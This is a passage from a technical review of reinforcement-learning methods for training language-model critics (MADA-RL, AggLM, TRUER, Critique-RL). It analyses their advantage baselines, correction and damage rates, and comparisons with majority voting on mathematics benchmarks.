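$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the critic's answer matches the ground truth and 0 if it does not. $R_{\text{len}}$ is a smaller reward for brevity, which compares the output with the others sampled for the same prompt. It runs from 0.5 for the shortest output to −0.5 for the longest, but a wrong answer can never get more than 0 from it. With $R_{\text{len}}$ set to 0, the possible advantages are:

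| Generators that are right | Critic is right | Critic is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | +2.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| 1 of 3 | +1.33 | −0.67 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | +0.67 | −1.33 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.00 | −2.00 | 2 |

In the second column, where the critic is right, its advantage is highest when every generator is wrong and zero when all three are right. This resembles a bonus for correction, which is presumably why Pulici and colleagues expect the formula to discourage imitation. But the third column, where the critic is wrong, falls by the same amount as the second. The critic gets no penalty for repeating an error that all three generators made, and the largest penalty for replacing an answer they all got right with a wrong one.

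The subtracted number is the generators' average accuracy against the ground truth, though the researchers describe it as the generators' consensus. This average can be lower than the accuracy of the generators' most common answer, so a critic can beat it by copying. If two of the three generators give the right answer and the critic repeats it, its advantage is +0.67. In the earlier example of 100 problems, the most common answer was right 70% of the time and a typical generator 62% of the time. A critic that always repeated the most common answer would have an average advantage of 2 × (0.70 − 0.62) = +0.16, despite never correcting that answer.

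### Why the subtraction does not favour correction

Training moves the critic's parameters in a direction that depends on the advantage of each output it samples. The relevant quantity is what the subtracted baseline adds to this direction on average. Write $b$ for the baseline, here $2\,\text{acc}_G$, and use the earlier notation, with $q$ for the prompt, $o$ for the output and $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ for the output's probability. Averaged over the outputs the critic might write, the baseline's contribution is, up to a minus sign,

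$$\sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\; b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b \sum_o \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In the first step, the probabilities cancel because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 for any parameters, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The proof requires $b$ to be the same for every output the critic might write, which is true in MADA-RL because the program fixes $\text{acc}_G$ before the critic writes anything.

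This is a standard result, and it covers baselines that depend on other agents' actions. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) proved it in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* for teams of agents that each control one unit in the video game StarCraft. All agents on a team share one reward, so an agent can look good because its teammates played well. To isolate one agent's contribution, they subtract the reward they would expect if that agent had chosen its action again while the others kept theirs. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) contains the same proof for language models that work together.

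$\text{acc}_G$ can serve as a baseline even though it comes from the ground truth, which the critic never sees. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that a baseline may use hidden information, such as a reference answer, as long as it does not depend on the output being scored. A baseline that used the critic's own mark could shift the average.

A simple case shows why the table's bonus disappears. Suppose the critic is right on some prompt with probability $p$, and training adjusts only the log-odds of its being right. The average push towards the right answer is then

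$$p\,(1-p)\,(A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}})$$

With $p$ at 25%, this is 0.25 × 0.75 × 2 = 0.375 in every row of the table. The push comes entirely from encouraging correct outputs when the generators are all wrong, and entirely from discouraging wrong outputs when they are all correct.

The same holds for a critic deciding whether to repeat the most common answer. In an earlier example, the critic gave this answer a 60% chance of being wrong, and if it was wrong, the critic's own alternative had a 40% chance of being right. With MADA-RL's doubled reward, repeating earns 0.80 on average and overruling earns 0.48. Suppose two generators gave the common answer and the third gave the alternative. Over many such prompts, $2\,\text{acc}_G$ averages about 0.69. Subtracting it leaves 0.11 for repeating and −0.21 for overruling. The gap is still 0.32, so the critic still does better by repeating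 the common answer, even though that answer is probably wrong.

The baseline's average contribution is zero on each prompt, so it is also zero across any mixture of the thousands of problems a single critic learns from, even though the bonus is largest where correction matters most. To change the incentive, a developer has to change the gap in reward between right and wrong answers or change which problems the critic sees. Critique-RL's rewards give corrections more weight, and AggLM's training set includes more problems on which the majority is wrong.

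The length reward does affect the average direction, because it depends on the output. It favours short correct answers, which could encourage repetition if accepting a worked solution takes fewer tokens than solving the problem again. Pulici and colleagues did not test this.

### What can still differ from ordinary GRPO

Ordinary GRPO also subtracts a baseline, the group's average reward. If the choice of baseline were the only difference, the two methods' updates would point in the same direction on average, but GRPO's would be smaller because its average includes the output being scored. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this multiplies the advantage by $(G-1)/G$, which is 3/4 with MADA-RL's four outputs per prompt. They also show that subtracting the group's average cancels any constant added to all the rewards in the group.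 Subtracting $\text{acc}_G$ from the rewards before running ordinary GRPO would therefore not change the updates. It has an effect only if it replaces the group average, as it does in the published formula.

Even if the average is unchanged, a real training run can still give a different result because it uses a limited number of samples. The difference is clearest when the four outputs are all right or all wrong. With a reward of only 0 or 1, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group. MADA-RL gives four wrong outputs −0.67 each if one of the generators was right, so the critic becomes less likely to write them again.

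Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with four outputs per prompt. In one logged run, the outputs were all correct or all incorrect in 69% of the groups. Training with the group average as the baseline raised accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%. Giving every correct output +1 and every incorrect one −1, which amounts to a fixed baseline, raised it to 73.8%. With eight outputs per prompt, the gap was smaller, with 81.7% for the group average and 85.8% for the fixed baseline. The group-average method also divided by the standard deviation, so the baseline was not the only difference between the two methods.

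MADA-RL uses four outputs per prompt, the group size at which Nie and colleagues found the largest effect. But its baseline varies, and where correction is hardest, with all three generators and all four critic outputs wrong, every advantage is 0 apart from the length reward. The same happens when all of them are right. A critic that always repeats unanimous answers therefore gets no signal about correctness from those problems under either method. Even a negative advantage would help only if the critic still had some chance of finding the right answer. Otherwise, discouraging its wrong outputs would on average only move probability to other wrong outputs.

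Ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, but the MADA-RL formula does not. This division changes what the model learns on average. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the effect a difficulty bias, because it weights problems by how often the model solves them. Bay and Yearick work out that with large groups the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the chance of a right answer. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time gets about 2.3 times the weight of one it solves half the time. Dropping the division removes this extra emphasis on rare successes, which a developer would want to keep if those successes were corrections.

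The division also interacts oddly with the length reward. For example, four wrong outputs with evenly spaced lengths receive length rewards of 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63, so it encourages the two shortest wrong answers quite strongly. Under MADA-RL, if the generators were all wrong as well, the advantages stay at 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5. This difference could help the critics, but it has little to do with rewarding them for beating the generators.

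Using $\text{acc}_G$ as a baseline may also help by reducing noise. Updates are usually less noisy when the baseline predicts the reward well, and $\text{acc}_G$ contains information about how hard a problem is. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a separate network to predict rewards, giving it the other outputs for the same prompt and their marks as input. On a task about predicting what programs do, using these predictions as the baseline led to better training than using the group average, and the improvement could only have come from reducing noise. Foerster and colleagues found a similar benefit in StarCraft. In battles between two teams of five marines, agents trained with their baseline won 81% of the time, compared with 71% with a baseline that ignored the other agents' choices.

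But $\text{acc}_G$ measures the generators' accuracy, and the critic may do much better. Suppose one generator in three is right and the critic has learned to find the right answer every time. If the baseline were the group average, it would equal the maximum accuracy reward, and every output would get an advantage of 0. MADA-RL still gives each output +1.33. By the proof above, the resulting updates cancel on average, so they add noise and teach the critic nothing. The program computes $\text{acc}_G$ once, before the critics start training, so the baseline doesn't rise as they improve.

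Clipping can break the equivalence too. GRPO uses it to limit how much a batch of samples can change an output's probability, and Pulici and colleagues set this limit at 20%. The limit applies to increases in probability when the advantage is positive and to decreases when it is negative, so a baseline that changes an advantage's sign also changes which limit applies. Bay and Yearick note that clipping has no effect on the first update, when the model is still the one that wrote the samples. Later updates reuse those samples after the model has changed slightly, and the proof no longer strictly applies to them. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), lowering the baseline in that situation puts more weight on successes and less on suppressing failures. MADA-RL's baseline would have this effect on problems where the critic is more accurate than the generators.

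Two baselines can produce updates with the same average direction and the same amount of noise, yet lead to different results. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Beyond variance reduction* with a program that chose among three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines, one above the value that minimizes noise and the other the same distance below it. With the lower baseline, the program tended to reinforce whatever it had just tried, and some runs settled on the second-best option. With the higher one, it switched options more readily, and all 15 runs found the best option. If the same holds for MADA-RL, critics would commit quickly on problems the generators get wrong and slowly on problems the generators get right. Nobody has checked whether that happens in a language model trained this way.

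Pulici and colleagues say they did not analyse how their baseline affects convergence or noise. Any of these effects might help or hurt, but none is itself a reward for correction.

### Accuracy on five benchmarks

The researchers tested the system on five sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school competitions to university science. They compared it with other models built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter base, using three copies of each as generators and three more as critics. Average accuracy was 39.9% with the untrained base model in every role and 41.9% with the MADA-RL agents, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). Accuracy rose on all five sets. It increased from 23.0% to 26.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but only from 19.6% to 20.0% on the 2025 edition.

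This gain combines better generators with better critics. The experiments without a critic round help to separate them:

| Model used in both roles | Average of single answers | Average after the critic round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 36.1% | 39.9% | 3.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 35.3% | 39.4% | 4.1 |
| STILL-3, retrained with an adapter | 36.3% | 41.3% | 5.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 39.3% | 44.3% | 5.0 |
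| MADA-RL | 36.7% | 41.9% | 5.2 |

MADA-RL's generators were already 0.6 points better than the base model, so at most 1.4 of the 2.0 points came from the critic round. Removing that round lowers the score by 5.2 points, the largest drop of any model tested, and Pulici and colleagues take this as a sign that the critics had specialized. But DeepScaleR and the retrained STILL-3 gained 5.0 points from the same round, although they had not been trained to read other models' answers. The margin of error on each gain is about half a point. The untrained base model gained 3.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving a model three answers to read and a second attempt.

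The most direct test of the baseline was to train another set of critics with the standard GRPO advantage. Their accuracy was 41.1%, or 0.8 points lower. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −1.8 to +0.2 points (p = 0.095), so it could be due to chance. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge this and do not base their argument on this difference. The critics trained with the standard advantage still beat the untrained system by 1.2 points, more than half of the total gain.

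These figures are also less certain than they look, because the ten repetitions behind each comparison are ten rounds of answers from the same trained models. Two sets of critics trained in the same way might differ by a few tenths of a point by chance, and the p-values don't account for this. The published formula also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so even a reliable difference of 0.8 points would not show that subtracting the generators' accuracy was responsible.

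MADA-RL may still be a reasonable way to train a small model. It beat several other low-cost versions of the base model, and the two models that beat it, DeepScaleR and STILL-3, were trained by adjusting all 1.8 billion parameters on larger datasets. But these comparisons measure the whole system, so they don't show whether the critics learned to correct errors.

### The critic improvement rate

Pulici and colleagues base that claim on the critic improvement rate, which measures how often the critics fix a mistake in the generators' consensus. MADA-RL had the highest rate, 19.6%, compared with 18.5% for the untrained model and 19.3% for Open-RS2, a lightly trained model that was slightly less accurate than the untrained one. They conclude that the trained critics have learned to correct errors rather than imitate.

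The improvement rate is a share of all questions, not just those the generators got wrong, so it is not a correction rate in the sense used here. A system whose generators make more mistakes has more to correct. DeepScaleR, the most accurate system, had the lowest improvement rate, 16.9%.

A rough conversion is possible with the generators' average accuracy. MADA-RL's generators were wrong 63.3% of the time, and 19.6 divided by 63.3 gives a correction rate of about 31%. The final accuracy then implies a damage rate through the formula from the first section:

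| Model used in both roles | Improvement rate, of all questions | Estimated correction rate | Implied damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 18.5% | 29% | 41% |
| Open-RS2 | 19.3% | 30% | 43% |
| STILL-3, retrained with an adapter | 18.8% | 30% | 38% |
| DeepScaleR | 16.9% | 28% | 30% |
| MADA-RL | 19.6% | 31% | 39% |

On these estimates, MADA-RL still has the highest correction rate, but only by one or two points. Its critics corrected answers on 19.6% of questions but raised accuracy by only 5.2 points, so they must have spoiled right answers on about 14.4% of questions. The figure for the untrained model is 14.7%. DeepScaleR made the fewest corrections but reached the highest accuracy because it spoiled the fewest right answers.

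The estimates assume that "consensus" means average accuracy, as it does in the advantage formula. If it means the most common answer, and that answer is right more often than a single generator, the implied damage is even greater. If a question counts as corrected when any one of the three critics gets it right, the damage could be much smaller. Pulici and colleagues do not specify which definitions they use, and they do not report a damage rate that would settle the question.

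The paper gives no margin of error for the improvement rate. MADA-RL's rate differs from the untrained model's by 1.1 points and from Open-RS2's by 0.3. The margins on the accuracy figures are about 0.3 points for each model, so a 0.3-point gap in the improvement rate could easily be noise.

The gap could also be partly due to the critics reading different answers. MADA-RL's three generators were trained on separate problems, while each comparison used three identical copies of one model. More varied generators are more likely to produce one right answer among several wrong ones, and a critic can then "correct" the wrong ones by choosing the right one. A fair comparison would give every critic the same answers.

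The most important missing figure is the improvement rate of the critics trained with ordinary GRPO. They read answers from the same generators as the MADA-RL critics and differed only in how training computed the advantage. If their rate were also about 19.6%, the effect would come from training critics at all, and the new baseline would have added nothing. Pulici and colleagues compare the MADA-RL critics only with models that were not trained as critics, so the 19.6% rate can't support the claim that their formula caused the improvement.

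### The missing comparison with voting

MADA-RL calls a model six times and generates about 33,800 tokens per question. With the same six calls, the generators could each answer twice and a program could pick the most common answer. Pulici and colleagues state that they have not compared their system with voting at equal compute, which they call the most informative comparison still open. Their experiment without a critic round does not provide this comparison, because it measures the accuracy of a single generator rather than that of a vote among several.

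Voting alone can produce gains of this size. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 72.1% on seven benchmarks with a single answer and 76.9% with a majority vote. This 4.8-point gain is close to the 5.2 points from MADA-RL's critic round, although the models and benchmarks differ. *Debate or Vote* concludes that voting accounts for most of the improvement usually credited to debate.

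Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting using 23 models. In the debate condition, three copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers twice after reading each other's. In the voting condition, the model answered nine times independently. On school word problems, a single answer was right 87.9% of the time, debate 91.2% and voting 91.0%. On commonsense questions, the figures were 72.6%, 78.3% and 80.6%. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because the models had to reread each other's work. Although debate was about as accurate as voting or less so, its revisions repaired more answers than they spoiled. They overturned 42.9% of the wrong majorities when all the debaters were copies of one model, and 63.7% when the debaters were different models.

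The number of tokens available for reasoning also affects how debate compares with voting. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) studied debates in which reading other answers left a model fewer tokens for reasoning. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the token limit was generous. MADA-RL allowed up to 32,768 generated tokens per answer and used about 5,600 on average, so its critics probably had enough tokens for reasoning. This evidence suggests that an untrained version of the system would roughly tie with voting.

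A second attempt might help even if the critic reads nobody else's answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with having each model revise only its own work. Both did better than a single attempt, but on a hard set of general-knowledge questions, revising alone did at least as well as debate for all three models tested. MADA-RL's experiments do not include a condition where models revise alone, so they do not show how much of the gain depends on the generators' answers.

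These studies all used critics that had not been specially trained for the role, and a trained critic might do better than a vote. To find out, researchers could compare a vote over six answers from the MADA-RL generators with a vote among the three critics after they have read three answers, using the same number of tokens for both methods.

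## Training on problems where the majority is wrong: AggLM

MADA-RL subtracts the generators' accuracy from the critic's reward, which doesn't change the critic's incentive to repeat a likely answer. AggLM, which researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University introduced in September 2025, uses an even simpler reward of 1 if the critic's final answer matches the ground truth and 0 if it doesn't. It trains the critic to overrule the generators by choosing training examples in which their most common answer is often wrong.

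### Hard and easy sets

The generator is the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B, and the critic starts as a copy of it. The generator wrote 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 math problems, and the researchers divided each problem's solutions into sets of eight. They give the critic a problem with one set of solutions, tell it that any, all or none may be right, and ask it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas into a final solution. They train the critic using ordinary GRPO with eight outputs per set.

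*The Majority is not always right* calls a set of solutions hard if its most common answer is wrong and easy otherwise. In a hard set, the right answer may appear in a minority of the solutions or in none. The researchers kept every hard set and added half as many easy ones, which raised the share of hard sets from 27% to 67%.

This filtering changes when the critic should overrule the most common answer. In an earlier example, a critic estimated that the most common answer had a 60% chance of being wrong, and that its own alternative had a 40% chance of being right in that case. Repeating the common answer gave the higher average reward. If the 60% holds for unfiltered data, discarding easy sets at random multiplies the odds of a wrong majority by 270/50 = 5.4, so the majority is wrong in 89% of similar sets in the filtered data. The average reward is now 0.11 for repeating the common answer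 and 0.89 × 0.40 = 0.36 for overruling it. Overruling is now better whenever the unfiltered chance of a wrong majority is above 32%, compared with 71% before filtering.

### Why the mixture matters

The researchers trained separate critics on different mixtures of training data and tested them on four sets of 30 competition problems. Two sets came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and two from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

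| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | AIME 2025 | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 48.7% | 45.7% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 46.4% |
| 20 | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| 270 (no filter) | 46.7% | 43.0% |
| Untrained critic | 44.9% | 41.5% |

Training only on hard sets barely helped, and training on all sets helped only slightly more. With unfiltered data, a critic can earn most of the available reward by repeating the majority answer. Easy sets also tend to produce groups in which all eight outputs are correct, which give GRPO no training signal.

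The researchers attribute the failure of hard sets alone to sparse rewards. If all eight outputs are wrong, GRPO again has nothing to learn from. Another possible reason is that a critic trained only on hard sets is never rewarded for agreeing with the majority, and could learn to reject its answer without checking it. Neither explanation fits the second row very well. With five easy sets per hundred hard ones, rewards are nearly as sparse and agreement is rewarded nearly as rarely, yet this critic did almost as well as the best. A few examples where the majority is right seem to be enough, but nobody has established why.

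The filter may also help because it makes the training set more like the test sets. Majority voting is wrong on an average of 58% of problems across the test sets, compared with 67% of the filtered training problems and 27% of the unfiltered ones. On easier problems, the same critic might overrule too many right answers.

### Results on competition problems

| Method, with eight solutions from the 1.7B generator | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
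|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single solution | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority voting | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Untrained critic | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| AggLM | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| At least one solution is right | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

AggLM beat voting on all four tests, by 2.8 to 5.4 points. The untrained critic did worse than voting on both AIME tests, so the training made a difference. But each test has only 30 problems, so a 4-point gain is little more than one problem. The researchers sampled many sets of solutions for each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

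The last row shows the highest score possible for any method that picks one of the eight answers. AggLM closed about a quarter of the gap between voting and that score on AIME 2025, and more than half on HMMT 2024. A critic that writes its own solution can in principle exceed that score. In one published example, all eight solutions to a geometry problem were wrong, but AggLM worked out the correct answer, 510, though its reasoning wavered because one candidate had arrived at 508.

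The researchers did not report how often AggLM corrected wrong majority answers or replaced right ones with wrong ones, but its final accuracy gives a lower limit on the correction rate. On AIME 2025, the majority was wrong 54.1% of the time and AggLM scored 4.1 points higher, so it must have corrected at least 7.6% of the wrong majority answers. The true rate is higher if it also replaced some right ones.

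Unlike the MADA-RL experiments, the AggLM experiments include a comparison with extra votes. AggLM with eight solutions beat a vote over sixteen on every test except AIME 2024. It also used fewer tokens. On AIME 2025, the critic wrote about 3,200 tokens per problem, while each additional solution took about 10,600. Training the generator on the same problems raised its AIME 2025 accuracy only from 35.7% to 37.2%, so extra training data doesn't explain the gain.

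### Stronger generators and larger majorities

The researchers then gave AggLM solutions from Qwen3-8B, a generator that gets 69.3% on AIME 2025 with a single attempt. AggLM had not trained on this model's solutions and was much weaker at solving the problems itself. It still beat voting on all four tests, but by 1 point or less on AIME, where voting was already right about 80% of the time. On HMMT 2024 it beat voting by 8.4 points, 53.0% to 44.6%. The untrained critic beat voting by 4.0 points on the same test, so training accounts for roughly half of AggLM's gain.

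Poor candidate solutions seem to make the critic less accurate. When the 1.7B generator answered without its usual long reasoning, AggLM raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 15.4% with voting to 19.8%. But the same base model scores 35.7% when it reasons at length without seeing any candidate solutions, so AggLM would probably have done better on these problems by ignoring the candidates.

Its gains also depend on how many of the eight solutions share the most common answer. They are largest when that number is small, and when it is large AggLM only matches voting. It therefore helps mostly where the generators visibly disagree. If seven of eight solutions contain the same mistake, there is little evidence that AggLM will catch it. (Models often do share mistakes, a problem for every critic in this family.)

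A later experiment raises more doubt about whether this kind of training teaches a critic to read the reasoning. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained critics with AggLM's general method on a different dataset. They took sets in which four to seven of eight solutions were right, then swapped the final answers so that the majority answer became wrong while the reasoning stayed the same. The trained critics' accuracy fell by up to 64 points, and the untrained critics' by up to 52. The test is somewhat artificial, since it penalizes a critic for trusting any solution's stated conclusion as well as for counting votes. But the trained 1.7B critic also did worse than the untrained one on unaltered sets with at most three right solutions, scoring 22.0% against 25.8%.

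In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make the critic examine the reasoning by limiting what it sees. Their program finds the step where two lines of reasoning diverge, and the critic judges which continuation is sound. They trained the critic on pairs of right and wrong continuations, with the majority sometimes behind the right one and sometimes behind the wrong one, so that vote counts alone didn't reveal the answer. When a wrong majority had outvoted a right minority, the system recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on school arithmetic and 82% on a set of competition problems.

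### How often an untrained critic recovers the minority answer

A critic may not need special training to choose a minority answer. In *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026), four agents built on the same model answer a question by different methods, such as debate or step-by-step planning, and a final call to the model chooses among their answers. The test was *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The table counts only questions where at least one agent was right but a wrong answer got more votes than the right one, so majority voting would score zero.

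| Model | Questions with an outvoted right answer | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 140 | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 170 | 32.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 206 | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 209 | 22.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash recovered between 25% and 34% with three other prompts, so the result doesn't depend on one wording. Kankariya and Arık describe the recoveries as a net accuracy gain of about 2.3 points. That figure is the number of recovered answers divided by the total number of questions. It doesn't subtract the cases where the final call overruled a correct majority, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

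The critic needed some agreement among the agents to do much better than picking at random. When all four gave different answers, one of them was right in 20.7% of cases, but Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly only 5.8% of the time. On questions this hard, even when all four agents agreed, the final answer was right only 52.4% of the time.

### When the majority sets the reward

AggLM needs ground-truth answers to compute rewards and to tell hard sets from easy ones. Test-time reinforcement learning uses the majority answer instead. A model answers each problem many times and gets a reward for every output that matches the most common answer. The generator trains on its own votes, with no separate critic, so when the majority is wrong, it gets rewarded for wrong answers that AggLM would not reward.

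Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, give an example with 32 answers to one problem. Eighteen share the same mistake, ten are correct and four are wrong in other ways. The GRPO formula from the first section gives these advantages:

| Answer | Count | Reward for agreeing with the majority | Reward for matching the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistake | 18 | +0.88 | −0.67 |
| Correct | 10 | −1.13 | +1.48 |
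| Other mistakes | 4 | −1.13 | −0.67 |

Under the majority reward, training makes the shared mistake more likely and treats the correct answer the same as the four stray errors. The next batch will therefore tend to contain more than 18 copies of the mistake. Suppose each update changes the logarithm of an answer's share by that share times the answer's advantage, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Over three updates, the expected number of correct answers falls from 10 to about 6, then 3, then 2. Real updates are much smaller, but they change the shares in the same direction. Once all 32 answers agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward can no longer correct the mistake.

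Sampling more answers doesn't help a majority vote if the model favours the wrong one. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A vote over 33 samples is then wrong about 88% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 98%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this error from chance errors in small samples, and argue that it generally can't be detected without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

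How much damage this does in practice is less clear. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems during training. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, they classified 53.8% of the problems as degraded and 0.2% as newly learned. Accuracy on the degraded problems fell by 63 points on average, which should have lowered overall accuracy by about 34 points. Yet they report that the model's test accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two measurements must differ in some way that isn't obvious, so the count of degraded problems is shaky evidence.

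### Protecting or restoring the minority answer

Lin and colleagues propose minority-preserving sampling, a remedy that needs no ground truth. While the most common answer to a problem keeps changing from one update to the next, any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes also earns a small reward. In the example above, the ten correct answers would qualify and the four stray errors would not. A wrong answer with ten votes would also qualify, because the rule depends only on vote counts.

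The rule raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 27.6% for the Llama model, from 42.3% to 44.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.5% for Qwen3-4B. Two more safeguards, which shrink or skip risky updates, raised the averages to 29.2%, 45.5% and 59.7%. The method can help little when the model almost never finds the right answer, and its settings may need tuning for each dataset. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a more conservative rule that gives no positive reward when the vote is close. Neither rule can detect a mistake that the model makes consistently from the start.

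TRUER brings back some ground truth. Shen and colleagues train a critic on a small set of problems with known answers, then use it to check the votes on other problems. The critic reads one solution and gives it a score from 0 to 9. With $p$ for the score divided by 9, and $c$ equal to 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

$$1 - 2(p-c)^2$$

The reward is −1 for a confident mistake and about 0.5 for a score near the middle. It drops by 0.1 if the critic's stated reason contradicts its score. Malformed or cut-off output gets −1.2.

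As in AggLM, the training emphasizes cases where the majority is wrong, but it weights examples instead of discarding them. In one experiment, only 153 of 3,648 candidate solutions were correct but in the minority, and each counted about 32 times as much as a correct solution in the majority.

After this training, the critic stays fixed. It checks the generator's most common answer first and, if it rejects it, checks the second most common. If it accepts neither, the generator gets no reward on that problem. In the 32-answer example, the ten correct outputs would earn the reward only if the critic rejected the shared mistake and accepted the correct answer.

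TRUER did better than plain majority rewards in all nine combinations of model, critic and test, with gains from under 1 point to more than 10. The researchers repeated one of these experiments with three random seeds, training a 1.7B generator with a 4B critic. Average accuracy was 55.4% with majority rewards, 60.0% with TRUER and 64.7% with ground-truth rewards, so TRUER closed about half the gap.

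The critic mostly withholds rewards and seldom restores the right answer. On a fixed set of 92,160 outputs, it cut the number of rewarded wrong answers from 4,012 to 1,081. But when the vote had picked a wrong answer, the critic switched to the right one only 48 times and withheld the reward 357 times. It also withheld the reward from 99 correct majorities. In a separate training run without the check of the second answer, final accuracy was 0.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

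One success was a question about the smallest integer in the domain of $\sqrt{x-1}/(x-2)$. The answer is 1, but most of the generator's outputs gave 3. The critic rejected 3 and rewarded 1 on three occasions, and by the end of training 24 of 32 outputs were right. Training with majority rewards instead left all 32 wrong. The researchers picked this case because the contrast was so large. On another problem, the critic rejected the wrong majority answer eight times but never accepted a different one, and the generator never learned the right answer.

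Having a critic at all may matter more than giving it special training. In the first run of the repeated experiment, majority rewards gave 56.1%, an untrained 4B critic 59.2% and the trained one 59.4%. Training made a bigger difference on AIME 2024, where a 1.7B critic lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 19.0% before training and raised it to 21.5% afterwards. Some of the gain also comes from extra computation. When the majority-reward run continued until it had used as many GPU-hours as TRUER, it reached 59.1%, compared with TRUER's 59.4%. For a Llama model on the same test, extra computation didn't help, and TRUER stayed ahead, 60.2% to 47.5%.

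## Rewarding a critic when the revised answer is right: Critique-RL

AggLM's critic writes the final answer, so a program can grade it. When a critic only gives advice, the generator can revise its answer after reading the critique, and the critic is rewarded if the revision is right. Xi and colleagues, at Fudan University and ByteDance, found that critics trained only on this kind of reward became either too cautious or too aggressive. Their method, Critique-RL, also rewards the critic for correctly judging whether the original answer was right.

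### The loop of answer, critique and refinement

One round of training goes like this:

1. The generator solves a math problem and shows its reasoning.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, judges each step and the final answer, and suggests changes.
3. The generator reads the critique and writes a refinement.
4. A program compares both answers with the ground truth and computes the critic's reward.

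Only the critic learns from the reward. The researchers first trained the generator on about 22,000 worked solutions and 12,000 refinements so that it could act on a critique, then left it unchanged. The critic started by imitating 6,000 critiques from a small model of the same family, so the researchers didn't need a stronger model or human experts.

Two earlier systems used similar loops. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) trained a small critic to advise GPT-3 and GPT-4 on tasks such as searching Wikipedia for an answer. The critic's reward was the generator's score on the next attempt minus its score on the previous one. With four retries, GPT-3 succeeded on 54% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 50% when an untrained model wrote the advice. But the critic was told the previous attempt's score, so it only had to explain failures, not detect them.

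Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, removed that help. Their method, CTRL, trains a critic of computer programs and rewards it if the revised program passes every test. Before reinforcement learning, the critic imitates critiques that a model wrote with the test results in view. On difficult programming contest problems, where the generator got 7.9% right alone, the results were:

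| Critic | Right after revision | Correction rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
| After imitation | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |
| The same critic, five rounds of revision | 16.2% | 10.0% | 11% |

The rates here are recalculated from Xie and colleagues' figures, which add up only as shares of all problems. Reinforcement learning cut the damage sharply but hardly improved the critic's verdicts. The verdicts' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during imitation and then only to 69.1 during reinforcement learning. This fits what Xi and colleagues later found in mathematics.

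### Three rewards based on the refinement

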